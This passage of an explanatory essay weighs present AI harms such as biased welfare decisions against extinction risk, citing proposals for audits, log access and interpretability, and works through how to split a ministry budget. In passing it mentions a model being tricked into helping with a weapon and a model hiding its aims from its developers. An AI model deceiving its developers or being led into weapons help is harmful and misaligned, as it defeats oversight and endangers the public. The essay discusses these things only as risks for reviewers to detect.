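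The second cause is more convincing. A company that skips tests to beat a rival may release a biased model or a dangerous one. The hospital case is less like loss of control than it sounds, because the algorithm predicted costs, as it was designed to. Its designers could correct it by choosing a better measure of illness, without any advance in controlling AI.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social damage AI already does could make other existential risks worse, so reducing that damage would also make a catastrophe less likely. The paper describes how this might happen but leaves estimates of the size of the effect to later research. Without those estimates, officials cannot tell how much spending on present harms would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

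### Remedies that serve both causes

Brauner and Chan recommend four measures that would help with both present harms and the risk of extinction: more democratic control over the computing power and data that developers use, independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and more public money for research outside industry. They acknowledge that work on the two problems sometimes differs.

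AI companies keep detailed logs of how people use their models and what the models do, but outsiders rarely see them. Strauss and colleagues propose letting approved academics study samples, accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators demand whatever they need. Reviewers might find in the same logs both that a model gives worse advice to some groups and that someone has tricked it into helping with a weapon. The companies would need some protection from lawsuits, or they would have a reason to record less.

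The two fields also share some technical problems. Roytburg and Miller point out that AI ethics researchers who study transparency and AI safety researchers who study interpretability are both trying to understand opaque models. A method that showed why a model rejected Ruth might also help show whether it was hiding its aims from its developers.

Many other remedies help with only one problem, and even those that help with both require choices about how to use them. An audit team with 100 working days could spend 90 on weapons and ten on discrimination, or the other way round. If the law only required auditors to check that a company followed its own safety rules, most auditors would never test for racial discrimination, because most companies' rules do not require extra safeguards against it.

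### The next million pounds

Two causes can help each other and still compete for the next pound. Suppose the ministry had £4 million for AI risks and spent it all on audits. Alarm about extinction then leads parliament to raise the budget to £10 million, and officials give £5 million to audits and £5 million to control research. Claimants benefit from an extra £1 million of audits because other people feared extinction, so the alarm hasn't distracted the ministry from their problems. But officials could have given audits £6 million, and they still have to justify not doing so.

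The better use of the next £1 million can depend on how much has already been spent. Suppose the first £1 million of audits covers the largest welfare offices and prevents 6,000 wrongful stoppages, while the sixth covers small offices and prevents 1,000. If 100 stoppages are as bad as one death, as before, the first million is worth 60 lives and the sixth is worth ten. If every million spent on control research saves 30 lives in expectation, officials should fund the first million of audits before any control research, but should not fund the sixth. They should spend nothing on audits only if control research saves at least 60 lives per million, and nothing on control research only if it is worth less per million than even the least valuable audits they could afford.
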